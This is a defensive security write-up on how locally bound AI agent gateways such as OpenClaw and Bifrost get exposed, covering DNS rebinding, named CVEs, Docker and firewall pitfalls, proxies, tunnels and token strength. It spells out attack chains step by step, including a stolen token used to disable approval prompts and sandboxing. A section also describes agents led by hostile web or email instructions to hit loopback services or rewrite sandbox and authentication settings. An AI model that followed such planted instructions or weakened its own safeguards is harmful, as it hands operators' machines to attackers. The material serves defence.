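A gateway built entirely from genuine, up-to-date packages still carries out commands from anyone it accepts as its operator. OpenClaw's first defence against strangers is to listen only on 127.0.0.1. This blocks connections from other machines but not from the gateway's own machine, where a browser may be running code from dozens of websites.

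### What the operating system enforces

A program that listens for connections gives the operating system an address and a port, and the system passes it only the connections made to that pair. Suppose a laptop has the address 192.168.1.20 on a home network and its gateway listens on 127.0.0.1, port 18789. A phone on the same network can't reach the gateway by connecting to port 18789 at 192.168.1.20. It can't use 127.0.0.1 either, because on the phone that address refers to the phone itself. If someone on the network sends the laptop a crafted packet addressed to 127.0.0.1, the laptop's operating system normally discards it.

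This protection works even when the gateway's login code is faulty. Several of the LiteLLM flaws described earlier let a caller without a valid key read data or open a tool session. An attacker scanning the internet can't use such a flaw directly against a gateway that listens only on loopback.

### Other users and programs on the same machine

A loopback port has no owner or file permissions, so any account on a shared server can normally connect to port 18789, as can a background service or a game. All these connections reach the gateway from 127.0.0.1, which identifies the machine but not the person or program that connected. The request may even have started on another machine, because a local proxy can forward outside traffic.

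On Linux and macOS, a gateway can instead listen on a Unix domain socket, which appears as a file and has permissions that limit which accounts can connect. Web pages can't connect to one, so a gateway with a web interface still needs a network port.

According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the set-up process therefore generates a token even for a loopback gateway, and the gateway refuses WebSocket connections if no authentication is configured. How much the token helps depends on which files the other program can read. Malware running under the user's own account can usually copy the token from OpenClaw's state directory. The token does keep out other accounts on the machine, provided the file permissions are right, and confined programs that have network access but can't read the user's files. The Canvas flaw mentioned earlier removed this protection for one component.

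A loopback address is also a poor way to identify a server. If the gateway isn't running, another program can take its port and wait for a client to send the token. In *Don't treat loopback addresses*, Mohanathas (2017) asked the developers of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, to let secure web pages load content from local programs. In the developers' discussion that year, Brent Fulgham objected that a page has no guarantee that the server on a local port is the one it expects.

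### What the same-origin policy leaves open

Some websites contact programs on their visitors' computers. *Web Weirdness* (ericlaw, 2023) reports that the login page of the investment company Fidelity tried to open WebSocket connections to a series of local ports, including ones used by remote-control software. *Local Network Access Standard* (van Ieperen, 2026), a master's thesis on browser security, cites a study that found 116 of the 100,000 most popular websites making local requests in 2020 and 90 in 2021. Some were checking for fraud or bots, and others were communicating with their own desktop programs. A malicious page can use the same kind of connection to look for an agent gateway.

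The browser restricts such requests mainly through the same-origin policy, which normally prevents a script from one origin from reading a response from another unless the other server permits it. A page at https://news.example could send a simple request to http://127.0.0.1:18789, but its script couldn't read the response. For requests that an ordinary web form couldn't make, such as one with a JSON body or an authorization header, the browser first checks whether the server allows the request and sends it only if the server does.

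The policy does much less to stop attacks that don't require reading the response. In cross-site request forgery, a page sends a command that another service carries out. MDN's *Local network access* gives the example of a website that changes the DNS settings of a visitor's router, which then directs the visitor to fake sites. A gateway that requires a token in a request header resists this attack because the hostile page doesn't have the token and the browser doesn't add it automatically, the way it might add a login cookie.

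WebSockets have no equivalent restriction. The connection starts as an HTTP request to switch protocols. If the server accepts, a page from any origin can send messages and read every reply. The browser includes an Origin header in that first request, and the page's script can't change it. The server has to check the header and refuse origins it doesn't recognise. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), a report by the security company depthfirst, found that OpenClaw's server did not make this check.

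The server should compare the whole origin with a short list of permitted ones, because a looser test can fail. Van Ieperen gives the example of a driver program from the hardware maker ASUS, which checked only whether the origin contained ASUS's domain name. An attacker could pass this check by using a longer domain that contained the name. Another weakness in the program then let a security researcher run code on the computer.

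A command-line client usually sends no Origin header, so a gateway may have to accept connections without one. This doesn't let web pages in, because browsers always include the header when they open a WebSocket. But a program outside the browser can set the header to any value, so an Origin check protects against web pages but can't replace a token.

### DNS rebinding and the Host header

An attacker can sometimes get around the same-origin policy by changing the address behind a domain name. This is called DNS rebinding, after the Domain Name System, which translates names into network addresses. Van Ieperen describes the attack against a home router. Against an agent gateway, it would work like this:

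1. The attacker runs a web server for evil.example on port 18789, the port that the gateway uses.
2. The victim opens a page from that server. The attacker's DNS server gives the site's real address and tells the browser to remember it for only a few seconds.
3. A script on the page waits for that time to pass and then sends another request to evil.example.
4. The DNS server now answers with 127.0.0.1, so the browser sends the request to the gateway.
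5. The scheme, name and port are the same as before, so the browser treats the gateway's response as coming from the page's own origin and lets the script read it.

The gateway can detect rebinding from the Host header, which contains the name and port the browser was asked to contact. In a genuine local request, the header is localhost:18789 or 127.0.0.1:18789. After rebinding, it is still evil.example:18789, because the attacker changed only the address the name resolves to. A gateway that accepts only its own names rejects the request, and the attacker's script can't change the header.

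An exact Origin check also stops a WebSocket connection from such a page, because the origin is still evil.example. The check isn't enough for ordinary web requests, because browsers often omit the Origin header when a page fetches data from what appears to be its own site. OpenClaw serves web pages and WebSockets on the same port, so both checks matter.

Comparing the Origin header with the Host header does not stop DNS rebinding, because after rebinding both contain the attacker's domain. OpenClaw has an optional setting that falls back on the Host header when checking origins. In its documentation, OpenClaw warns operators to treat this setting as dangerous and advises them to consider DNS rebinding when they deploy the gateway.

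Rebinding has let attackers run commands through other local services. In 2017, the researcher Tavis Ormandy found that a website could use rebinding to control Transmission, a file-sharing program with a background service. One of Transmission's settings runs a command when a download finishes, so a website that could change the settings could also run code. Van Ieperen describes a more recent case in MCP Inspector, which is used to test connections between models and outside tools and also lacked proper authentication.

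A token would have made both attacks much harder. Rebinding lets a page exchange messages with a local service, but it doesn't reveal a secret the browser has saved for another origin. The browser keeps data saved at http://127.0.0.1:18789 separate from data saved at http://evil.example:18789, even when both addresses reach the same program.

### CVE-2026-25253: the control page gave away its token

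OpenClaw's control page, the web interface through which a user operates the gateway, saves the gateway's token in the browser. It can also connect to a gateway at another address. In versions before 2026.1.29, the page accepted a new gateway address from a parameter in its URL. It saved the address and connected immediately, without asking the user, and sent the saved token in the connection request. An attacker could therefore make a link that opened the victim's control page and caused it to send the token to the attacker's server.

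The token alone wasn't enough to control a gateway on loopback, because the attacker's computer still couldn't reach it. The missing Origin check solved this problem for the attacker. depthfirst's report describes an attack in these steps:

1. The victim opens the attacker's page, which opens the control page in a background window using the prepared link.
2. The control page sends its token to the attacker's server.
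3. The attacker's page, still running in the victim's browser, opens a WebSocket to the gateway on loopback and presents the stolen token.
4. With the operator's rights, the page turns off the approval prompts for dangerous commands and moves command execution out of the sandbox. It can then run any command on the machine.

The victim only had to open the page. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and confirms that binding to loopback did not prevent the attack. The flaw affected anyone who had logged in to the control page. The sandbox did not protect them either, because the token that let a client use the gateway also let it change the sandbox settings.

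Version 2026.1.29 makes the user confirm a new gateway address before the page connects to it. This stops the silent leak, although a user can still be tricked into confirming. depthfirst lists only versions up to 2026.1.24-1 as vulnerable, but the advisory lists versions up to 2026.1.28, which is the safer range to use. Updating doesn't cancel a token that has already leaked, so anyone who may have opened such a link should also replace the token.

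A longer token would not have helped, because the attacker stole the token instead of guessing it. An Origin check would have stopped the attacker's web page from using the stolen token, but anyone who could reach the gateway another way could still have used it.

### CVE-2026-32025: a web page could guess the password

Four weeks later, Oasis Security published an attack that didn't need a leaked secret. It worked on gateways that used a password, and it combined three weaknesses that all came from trusting local connections too much.

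By then, OpenClaw checked the origin of connections that identified themselves as the control page, but not of some other types of client, so a script on any website could connect by claiming to be one of those. The gateway limited failed logins, but it didn't count, slow down or log wrong guesses from loopback connections. Once the script had found the password, the gateway approved it as a new paired device without asking the user. A device connecting from elsewhere would have needed the user's approval.

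In its laboratory, Oasis made hundreds of password guesses a second from a script in a browser. At 500 guesses a second, the script can try a list of 1,000 common passwords in two seconds and a list of one million in about 33 minutes. If the password is equally likely to be anywhere on the longer list, finding it takes about 17 minutes on average. The victim has to keep the page open while the script runs, but it isn't unusual to leave a browser tab open that long.

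Oasis carried out the whole attack from an unrelated website, and nothing on the screen alerted the user. But its headline claim that any website could take over the agent is too broad. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026), the gateway had to be using a guessable password. A long random token can't be guessed at this speed. The database rates the flaw moderate, while Oasis reports that OpenClaw's team rated it high. The higher rating is more realistic for someone with a short, self-chosen password, since the attacker needed only a visit to a web page and some time.

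OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours. Version 2026.2.25 checks the origin of every direct WebSocket connection from a browser and limits failed guesses from web pages, even over loopback. It also no longer pairs browser clients automatically, except for the control page. It still automatically pairs other programs that connect directly over loopback, so a local program with the token or password doesn't need the user's approval.

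Both gateways required authentication, but a web page got past it each time. In January, the user's browser leaked the secret, and in February, the gateway allowed unlimited guesses. A secret protects a loopback gateway only if the gateway also rejects unknown origins and limits guesses from local connections.

Having no authentication at all is worse, because an attacker doesn't need a leaked token or a weak password. Some versions of OpenClaw's Browser Relay, an optional extension that lets the agent control a browser, opened a WebSocket on loopback that required no token. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026), any website could connect to it, steal login cookies and run code in the user's other tabs. The attack only required a visitor who had the extension installed and enabled. Version 2026.2.1 fixed this.

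### What browser permission prompts cover in late 2026

Browser makers have since added their own restriction, called Local Network Access. It divides addresses into public, local (such as those on a home network) and loopback. When a public website tries to contact a local or loopback address, the browser asks the user for permission. In browsers based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the loopback prompt describes the request as "Access other apps and services on this device".

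Abuse by large companies helped speed up this change. In June 2025, researchers disclosed that Meta and Yandex tracking scripts on ordinary websites had been passing information to the companies' Android apps through local ports. The scripts could link a person's browsing to the apps on their phone, even in private browsing mode.

The first versions of the prompt did not cover WebSockets, so they would not have stopped either attack on OpenClaw. The table shows when each browser began showing the prompt.

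| Browser | Ordinary web requests | WebSocket connections |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome and other Chromium browsers, such as Edge, Brave and Opera | Chrome 142 (October 2025) | Chrome 147 (April 2026) |
| Firefox | Version 153 (July 2026), for all users | Version 154 |
| Safari | No prompt as of July 2026 | No prompt as of July 2026 |

The Chrome dates come from Visualware, a maker of network-testing software, and match the plan for WebSockets in Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026). Mozilla's *153.0 Firefox Release* (2026) announced the restrictions for all Firefox users. *Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, by the developer smayya, extended them to WebSockets in the next version. The current Firefox is 161.0.1, so anyone who keeps Chrome or Firefox up to date has both protections.

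Safari users can't count on a permission prompt unless they have seen their own version show one. WebKit, Safari's engine, had no such prompt in late July 2026, when Gower (2026) was still adding the basic check in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*. An older restriction had also been relaxed. Safari 18 stopped secure pages from loading unencrypted content from the same computer, and Kataoka (2024), in *Loading is blocked when trying to load localhost content from HTTPS website*, reported that this broke a login service that businesses used. WebKit allowed such requests again in March 2025, and researchers later warned that the change made it easier for websites to pass tracking identifiers to apps.

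The prompt works well against ordinary DNS rebinding because the browser checks the address it connects to, not just the name. A rebinding page usually has to use unencrypted HTTP, since the gateway has no valid certificate for the attacker's domain. According to MDN, browsers with these restrictions refuse local requests from such pages without asking the user.

The protection has gaps, however. As of February 2026, Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) for service workers stated that Chrome did not apply its check when a whole browser window navigated to a local address. Van Ieperen mentions a newer form of rebinding that uses this gap, though it opens a new window that the user may notice. At that time, Chrome also did not check requests from a local address to loopback, so a page served by a compromised device on the home network could contact the gateway without a prompt.

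The attack on the control page shows why the first of these gaps matters. It began by opening the victim's control page in a separate window. The page then connected from the victim's machine to a public server, which Local Network Access doesn't restrict, so a current browser could still have let the token leak. The browser would have shown its prompt only when the attacker's page tried to connect to the gateway, and by then the attacker would have had the token.

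Users may also click "Allow". Alexey Proskuryakov, another WebKit engineer, argued in 2018 that asking people whether a site may contact a local port "for an unknown reason with unknown consequences" made no sense as a security measure. He wanted browsers to block these requests instead. Developers replied that many products depended on such requests. Arduino, for example, used a local program to connect its website to circuit boards, and shops used local programs to connect browser-based tills to card terminals. Browser makers chose the prompt, which keeps such products working but leaves the user to judge each request.

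Proskuryakov's objection is still fair. Many prompts will come from legitimate or merely careless websites, and van Ieperen warns that people who see them often may start accepting them all. The permission is also broad. According to Chao's *Intent to Ship* (2026), Chrome now has separate permissions for local and loopback addresses. If an employee allows a company login page to contact an authentication app on the laptop, that page may also contact other loopback ports, including the gateway's. An attacker who plants a script in the login page gets the same access.

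On managed computers, users may never see a prompt, because administrators can approve sites in advance or turn the restrictions off. Chrome's restrictions also don't apply to WebView, the component that Android apps use to show web pages. The prompts are still useful as an extra layer, because they can stop an attack that exploits an undiscovered flaw in the gateway. But the gateway can't control which browser connects or what its user has allowed, so it still has to make its own checks.

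### Requests that come from the agent

An agent that runs on the gateway's machine can connect to loopback like any other local program. If it has a shell tool, hostile instructions in a web page or email could lead it to send a request to 127.0.0.1. The browser's same-origin policy and permission prompts don't apply, because the request doesn't go through a browser. Origin and Host checks don't help much, since a shell command can set both headers.

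A tool that fetches web pages carries a similar risk, even if the agent has no shell. In an attack called server-side request forgery, the attacker supplies an address, the tool requests it, and the local service receives a connection from its own machine. OpenClaw lists the option that lets the agent's browser reach private networks among its dangerous settings, so an operator should leave it off unless the agent needs an internal site.

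The software around an agent has the gateway's token, even if the agent does not. GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm, in the GitLab Advisory Database, describes a flaw in how OpenClaw forwarded message actions, such as requests to send or edit a chat message. The model could supply details that selected a gateway address on loopback. OpenClaw then sent the action and the gateway's credentials to that address without checking that it belonged to the real gateway, so a program listening on the chosen port could collect the credentials. Version 2026.5.2 fixed the flaw.

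The advisory rates it 5.5 out of 10, well below the two browser attacks. This seems right, because the attacker would have to both influence the model and have a program listening on the same machine. Another user on a shared server could run such a program, as ordinary users can normally listen on any free port above 1023. OpenClaw's code had treated a loopback address as safe to send a secret to, even though the address doesn't show which program will receive it.

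An attacker may not need the credentials if the agent already has a tool for managing the gateway. OpenClaw provides such a tool for the owner's use, with a guard meant to stop the model from changing protected settings. In April 2026, another advisory in the GitLab Advisory Database, GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc, reported that the guard did not protect several of these settings, including the sandbox policy and the gateway's own authentication. A model that had this tool and followed hostile instructions could make lasting changes to them.

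The gateway's login worked as intended in that case, since the request came through a tool with the owner's permission. A stronger password or a stricter Origin check would not have blocked it. An agent that reads email or web pages from strangers should therefore not have the gateway tool, and the operator should make configuration changes from a separate session.

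## Containers, proxies and tunnels that undo loopback binding

A gateway that was safe on loopback can become reachable from other machines, without any change to its code, when someone moves it into a container, puts it behind a web server or opens a tunnel to use it from a phone. In some of these set-ups the gateway still listens only on 127.0.0.1, so the operator can't tell from its settings that it is exposed.

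### Publishing a container's port

A container normally has its own network and loopback address, so 127.0.0.1 inside it refers to the container, not the host (the computer running it). If a gateway in a container listens only on loopback, even a browser on the host can't reach it. The operator therefore has the gateway listen on 0.0.0.0 inside the container and publishes its port, which means telling Docker, the program that runs the container, to forward a port on the host to the gateway's port.

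Listening on 0.0.0.0 inside a container is fairly harmless on its own. According to Docker's *Port publishing and mapping*, other machines can't reach an unpublished port under the default settings, although the host and other containers on the same network can. Publishing the port with -p 18789:18789 opens it on every address the host has, which the documentation calls "insecure by default". Using -p 127.0.0.1:18789:18789 instead allows connections only from programs on the host. On a rented server with a public address, leaving out 127.0.0.1 can expose the gateway to the internet.

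OpenClaw's Docker set-up script makes the gateway listen on all of the container's interfaces so that a browser on the host can use it through the published port, according to OpenClaw's *networking and storage*. OpenClaw does not start this way without authentication, so a gateway exposed by a careless `-p` option still requires a login.

In Docker versions before 28.0.0, another machine on the same local network segment could reach a port that the operator had published only to 127.0.0.1. Docker (2025) describes a similar problem with unpublished ports on Linux hosts whose firewall forwarded traffic by default. Neither weakness exposed ports to machines across the internet, but a machine on a shared office network could exploit both.

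An operator can make 127.0.0.1 the default address for published ports, but Docker's default network and user-created networks have separate settings for this. Services in Swarm, Docker's system for running containers on several machines, ignore both settings and always listen on 0.0.0.0.

### Why the host's firewall may not block the port

Many Ubuntu and Debian servers use a firewall tool called ufw. If Docker has published port 18789, the port stays open even after an operator tells ufw to block it.

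Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains why ufw rules do not affect traffic to published container ports. Linux applies a list of rules called INPUT to packets for the host itself, and ufw puts its rules there. When a packet arrives for a published port, Docker's rules first change its destination to the container's address. Linux then forwards the packet to the container instead of delivering it to the host, so it never checks the packet against the ufw rules in INPUT.

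Docker provides another list, DOCKER-USER, for the operator's own rules and checks it before Docker's rules. Docker rewrites a packet's destination before the packet reaches DOCKER-USER, so an ordinary rule there has to match the port inside the container, as Docker notes. If the operator has published container port 80 as port 8080 on the host, a rule that blocks 8080 does not stop traffic to the container.

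This also affects the sample rules in OpenClaw's documentation, which allow connections from private addresses, allow anyone to reach ports 80 and 443, and drop all other new connections. They would block internet traffic to a gateway on port 18789, but an administration page that listens on port 80 in its container would stay open to the internet, whatever port the operator had published it on. The rules also don't protect the gateway from other devices on an office network, because those devices have private addresses.

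IPv6 needs separate firewall rules. Docker can also use nftables, a newer Linux firewall system, but operators who switch to it have to migrate their DOCKER-USER rules. A firewall outside the host, such as a cloud provider's, avoids these problems because it filters traffic before Docker can redirect it.

Even a correct loopback binding can fail when other firewall rules interfere. Geerling's *Be careful, Docker might be exposing ports to the world* describes a server where several containers had ports published only to 127.0.0.1 but were still reachable from outside, probably because custom firewall rules conflicted with Docker's. This is a single case, but checking the port settings would not have revealed the problem.

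### Bifrost: safe as a binary, exposed as an image

Bifrost is an open-source gateway that routes requests to more than 20 model providers. Its management interface, where administrators change settings, required no authentication by default. The ordinary program binds this interface to localhost, but the official Docker image binds it to 0.0.0.0, so anyone who can reach the published port can use the interface.

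The difference became serious in September 2026, when JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-90898, a flaw in how Bifrost added MCP tools, rated 9.8 out of 10. Some of these tools are local programs that communicate with the gateway through standard input and output, so adding one means giving Bifrost a command to start it. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026), Bifrost ran the command immediately, before exchanging any MCP messages. Someone without credentials could therefore run any command on the gateway with a single web request.

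The container limited the damage to the host, but the command still ran with the gateway's permissions, and the gateway stores the API keys for every connected provider.

The flaw affects every version of Bifrost's HTTP transport (the part that runs as a server) before 2.1.0 if management authentication is off. Version 2.1.0 blocks callers who haven't logged in from registering such a tool. Version 2.0.0 fixed only an earlier flaw, and releases up to 1.6.11 have neither fix. Operators who can't update should turn on management authentication with strong credentials and keep the interface off untrusted networks. Both measures also make sense after updating, because the management interface controls much more than MCP tools.

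JFrog advises operators to assume that attackers have compromised any gateway that had its management interface exposed and authentication off, and to replace that gateway's virtual keys and provider keys. As of 22 September, CISA had not listed the flaw as exploited.

The earlier flaw, CVE-2026-86242, had the same root cause. JFrog's *JFSA-2026-001684572* (2026) explains that an unauthenticated caller could register a plugin by giving a web address, from which Bifrost downloaded the code. This time the official image was safer because it can't load such plugins. An attacker could make it send requests to addresses of their choice but couldn't run code. In both cases, the risk depended on which address the management interface listened on and what it allowed without a login, so neither case shows that containers are generally safer or more dangerous than ordinary programs.

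Shriki scanned about 3,000 internet-facing LiteLLM gateways and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. The scan can't show how many of those operators knew their gateway was public.

### A remote request that looks local

A reverse proxy can expose a gateway that listens only on loopback. Suppose an operator runs the web server nginx on the same machine as OpenClaw, and a visitor at 203.0.113.50 opens https://agent.example. nginx accepts the visitor's connection and opens a second connection to 127.0.0.1, port 18789. The gateway receives only the second connection, which comes from a loopback address.

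BlueBubbles, a program that relays Apple's iMessage, notifies OpenClaw of new messages by calling a web address, known as a webhook. The operator could set a password for the webhook, but OpenClaw's BlueBubbles connector accepted any request from a loopback address without checking the password, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026). This was tolerable as long as loopback requests originated on the same machine. Once the operator added a proxy that forwarded outside requests from a loopback address, anyone who could reach the proxy could send the agent fake messages and reactions.

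The flaw affects all versions before 2026.2.12, which fixed it. GitLab lists it with a score of 7.5 out of 10, which assumes that it harms confidentiality but not integrity. That fits poorly with an attack that inserts false messages. The main danger is probably what the agent does after reading a false message, because the message might appear to come from someone the agent obeys.

### Forwarded addresses and how callers forge them

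Proxies usually pass on the visitor's address in the X-Forwarded-For header, but a visitor can also include this header in the original request. If the visitor sets it to 127.0.0.1 and nginx appends the real address, the gateway receives "127.0.0.1, 203.0.113.50".

OpenClaw used to take the first address in the list, which is the one the visitor controls. OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* (2026) warns that this could affect which callers OpenClaw treated as local and how it counted failed logins. An attacker who invents a new address for every password guess never reaches a per-address limit. The advisory rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10, partly because OpenClaw's documentation already told operators to configure their proxies in a way that prevents the attack. Version 2026.2.21 fixed it.

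OpenClaw now reads the list from right to left. It skips loopback addresses and the addresses of proxies the operator has named as trusted, then takes the first remaining address. In the example, it stops at 203.0.113.50, before the forged entry.

This method can still fail if the operator trusts too many addresses. Suppose the trusted list includes a whole office network, and an attacker on that network at 10.0.0.7 sends a header containing 198.51.100.9. The proxy appends 10.0.0.7 to the header. The gateway skips 10.0.0.7 because it is trusted and takes 198.51.100.9 as the caller's address. The checklist in OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth* therefore tells operators to list only the proxy's address and never a whole subnet.

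The proxy should also overwrite the header to remove anything the visitor wrote in it. In nginx, setting the header to $remote_addr does this, while $proxy_add_x_forwarded_for appends to the visitor's text. With two proxies in a row, the outer one should overwrite the header and the inner one should append to it. Otherwise, the gateway receives only the outer proxy's address.

Naming the proxy also matters because a caller who connects to the gateway directly can write any header. The gateway should accept proxy headers only on connections from the proxy's address. If the proxy runs on the same machine, that address is 127.0.0.1, which every other local program shares. OpenClaw's documentation advises keeping a token or password in this case unless the operator trusts every program on the machine. The risk is greater if the gateway also accepts the user's identity from the proxy.

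### How OpenClaw handles unknown proxies now

If a request comes from loopback with forwarding headers but the operator hasn't named a trusted proxy, OpenClaw now rejects it before checking any password or token because, according to OpenClaw's *Rate limiting*, the gateway can't tell who sent it. The caller receives error 403 with the label proxy_attribution_required. If an operator adds nginx and forgets to name it as a trusted proxy, the control page doesn't work, which is much better than leaving it open to everyone.

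The check doesn't cover plugin webhooks, such as the one for BlueBubbles. These webhooks ignore the forwarded address but still use their own passwords or signatures.

It also depends on the proxy adding headers. A simple TCP forwarder copies data between connections without reading it, so it adds none. OpenClaw can't distinguish the forwarder's traffic from a local program's, and the documentation tells operators not to rely on such a forwarder for remote access. A stranger who connects through one still needs the token or password. But OpenClaw never locks out non-browser clients on loopback for wrong guesses under its default settings, and it approves new devices there automatically.

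### Who can connect through a tunnel

A tunnel carries connections, usually encrypted, from one machine to another. It is often the best way to reach a gateway from another machine, because the gateway can stay on loopback. Its safety depends on who can connect at the other end.

With SSH forwarding, the user's laptop listens on its own loopback address and sends each connection through an encrypted SSH session to the server, where the SSH service connects to the gateway at 127.0.0.1. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends this for personal use and administration. The traffic looks local to the gateway, as it does with a TCP forwarder, but opening the tunnel requires an SSH login. Once the tunnel is open, other programs on the laptop can also use it, as can a web page that gets past the browser's restrictions. SSH can also make the laptop accept connections to the tunnel from other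 machines on the network, which the user should avoid.

Tailscale connects a person's or company's devices in a private network called a tailnet. OpenClaw's *Tailscale* describes two ways to use it with the gateway bound to loopback. Serve makes the gateway available to the tailnet, and Funnel gives it a public web address.

| Method | Who can reach the gateway | What OpenClaw requires |
|---|---|---|
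| SSH forwarding | Anyone with a suitable SSH login, and programs on the computer where the tunnel starts | Token or password |
| Tailscale Serve | Devices that the tailnet's rules allow | A verified Tailscale identity for the control page by default, and normal authentication for the HTTP interfaces |
| Tailscale Funnel | Anyone on the internet | Password, even for devices in the tailnet |
| Listening directly on the Tailscale address | Devices that the tailnet's rules allow, and programs on the gateway's machine | Token, password or a trusted proxy |

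OpenClaw won't start with Tailscale Funnel unless the operator has chosen password authentication. When OpenClaw manages Serve or Funnel itself, it receives their tailnet and public traffic on a separate loopback port so that it can distinguish this traffic from that of local programs, which use port 18789. If the operator manually points a Tailscale route at port 18789, OpenClaw treats Tailscale like any other proxy and rejects its requests until the operator names it as trusted.

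Tunnels can also stay open after they are no longer needed. Current versions of OpenClaw close a managed route when the gateway stops, but older versions could leave it open after a forced shutdown. The command `tailscale serve status` lists the routes that still exist.

### Does OpenClaw ever choose a wider address?

If the operator hasn't chosen a bind mode and OpenClaw detects that it is in a container, it automatically listens on all interfaces (0.0.0.0), according to the current version of OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway*. The "auto" mode does the same. Turning on managed Serve or Funnel forces OpenClaw to bind to loopback.

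The other modes don't fall back to listening on more addresses. The "tailnet" mode falls back to loopback if Tailscale has no address at startup. With a custom address, OpenClaw refuses to start if it can't listen there. The documentation says only that "auto" prefers loopback outside a container, so it's somewhat unclear what happens if loopback isn't available. Setting "loopback" explicitly avoids this uncertainty.

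Earlier versions may have behaved differently. *Network Security*, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, lists 0.0.0.0 as the last resort for the loopback, tailnet, auto and custom modes. It also describes a startup check that stops the gateway if loopback mode produces a non-loopback address, so the fallback for that mode could hardly have exposed anyone. The guide mentions no such check for tailnet mode, so anyone running an old version in that mode should look at which address the gateway uses.

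### Testing from inside and outside

On the gateway's machine, the command ss -tln (or netstat -tln) lists the addresses programs are listening on. An entry for 127.0.0.1:18789 means loopback only, while 0.0.0.0:18789 means every IPv4 interface and [::]:18789 means every IPv6 interface and often IPv4 as well. Inside a container, the list normally shows 0.0.0.0 whether or not the port is published, so the operator should instead run docker inspect on the host to see the host address for each published port.

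These checks can't prove that a gateway is private. A gateway behind nginx or Funnel still appears to listen only on 127.0.0.1, because the proxy or tunnel accepts the outside connections. The operator also has to review the proxy's configuration and the Tailscale routes.

The outside test has to start from another network, such as a phone's mobile connection or a rented server. If the machine scans its own public address, the traffic stays inside the machine without passing through the router or the cloud provider's firewall. OpenClaw recommends scanning all 65,535 TCP ports with the tool nmap. On most servers, only SSH and the reverse proxy should answer. A public IPv6 address needs a separate scan, because a home router that hides a machine's IPv4 address may not protect its IPv6 address. A scan from another device on the local network shows what colleagues or guests could reach.

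A port scan can't find a gateway that shares port 443 with a website, so the operator should open the gateway's public address in a private browser window without logging in and check that the gateway refuses to do anything. The HTTP interfaces and each webhook need their own test because they may use different authentication, as the BlueBubbles flaw showed. To check the proxy, the operator can send a request from outside with an invented forwarded address and confirm that the gateway records the real address instead.

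These tests are worth repeating after any change to Docker, the firewall, the proxy or a tunnel. If a stranger could have used the gateway without logging in, the operator should close the route, then replace credentials as they would after a malicious installation. OpenClaw's runbook also recommends reviewing recent tool calls and configuration changes, since an intruder may have changed a setting to let themselves back in.

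## How gateway authentication works and where it breaks

Anyone who can reach a gateway's port must still authenticate. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. OpenClaw offers five ways to authenticate: a shared token, a shared password, a paired device key, or an identity supplied by a trusted proxy or a private network.

### Shared tokens and passwords

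A shared token or password is a secret that the gateway shares with all its clients. Clients send it in the WebSocket connection request or, on the gateway's HTTP interfaces, in the Authorization header. The gateway compares it with the secret in its configuration and rejects the caller if they differ. Token and password authentication work almost identically. According to OpenClaw's protocol documentation, a client can put the secret in either the token or the password field, because the gateway's mode determines only which configured secret it compares.

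The shared secret, a token or password, gives callers full operator rights. Over HTTP, a caller using it can ask for narrower permissions, but OpenClaw still grants full rights. If an operator gives the token to a monitoring script that only reads the gateway's status, anyone who steals it from the script can change the configuration, approve new devices and run the agent with the owner's rights.

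OpenClaw requires authentication even on loopback, unless an operator explicitly sets the authentication mode to "none". If a loopback gateway starts in token mode without a token, it generates a temporary one and doesn't save it, according to OpenClaw's Tailscale documentation.

A secret can also be set but provide no protection. At startup, OpenClaw rejects blank tokens and passwords, the placeholders from its published examples, and the words "undefined" and "null". JavaScript produces those two words when it converts a missing value to text, so a faulty setup script could otherwise make "undefined" the password.

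The setting gateway.remote.token is easy to misread. It holds the token a client sends to a gateway and doesn't protect the gateway on the same machine, which needs gateway.auth.token.

### How hard the secret is to guess

OpenClaw suggests creating a token with the command `openssl rand -hex 32`, which generates 32 random bytes and prints them as 64 characters. There are 2^256, or about 1.2 × 10^77, possible tokens. At a trillion guesses a second, an attacker would need about 2 × 10^57 years on average to find the right one, so guessing over a network is infeasible even without a limit on attempts.

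A password that someone made up may be on a list of common passwords, which makes the limit on wrong guesses important. OpenClaw locks out an address for five minutes after 10 wrong guesses within 60 seconds. An attacker who makes nine guesses a minute never triggers the lockout and still gets 12,960 guesses a day, enough to try 1,000 common passwords in under two hours. Trying one million would take 77 days from one address, but only about 19 hours from 100 addresses. The limit gives someone more time to notice the failed logins in the log, but it doesn't make a common password safe.

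OpenClaw's `security audit` command, which checks the gateway's configuration, warns about secrets shorter than 24 characters. This catches many bad passwords but misses long, predictable ones such as "passwordpasswordpassword", which has exactly 24 characters. A secret's strength doesn't depend on whether the configuration calls it a token or a password. Tailscale Funnel requires password mode, for example, but the operator can use a 64-character random string as the password. If a person has to type the password, six words drawn at random from a list of 7,776 give about 2^77 possibilities, far too many to guess online.

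OSV's *GHSA-5847-rm3g-23mw* describes a flaw in how OpenClaw limited failed webhook logins. The gateway kept separate counts for an IPv4 address and the same address written in its longer IPv6 form, so an attacker could use both to make 40 guesses a minute instead of 20. Version 2026.2.22 was due to fix this by converting every address to one form before counting. The gateway also keeps its counts in memory, so a restart clears them.

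By default, OpenClaw's gateway never locks out programs on its own machine, because a hostile program could otherwise keep the operator's command-line client from logging in. Instead, the gateway delays its replies to their wrong guesses. The OpenClaw project acknowledges that this doesn't stop a program that opens many connections at once, since the gateway checks the secret before delaying the reply, so a correct guess succeeds immediately. Web pages are not exempt from lockout, and the gateway counts their failures separately for each origin.

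### Secrets that leak

A random token can't be guessed, but anyone with a copy can use it because the gateway can't distinguish the owner from a thief who presents the same string.

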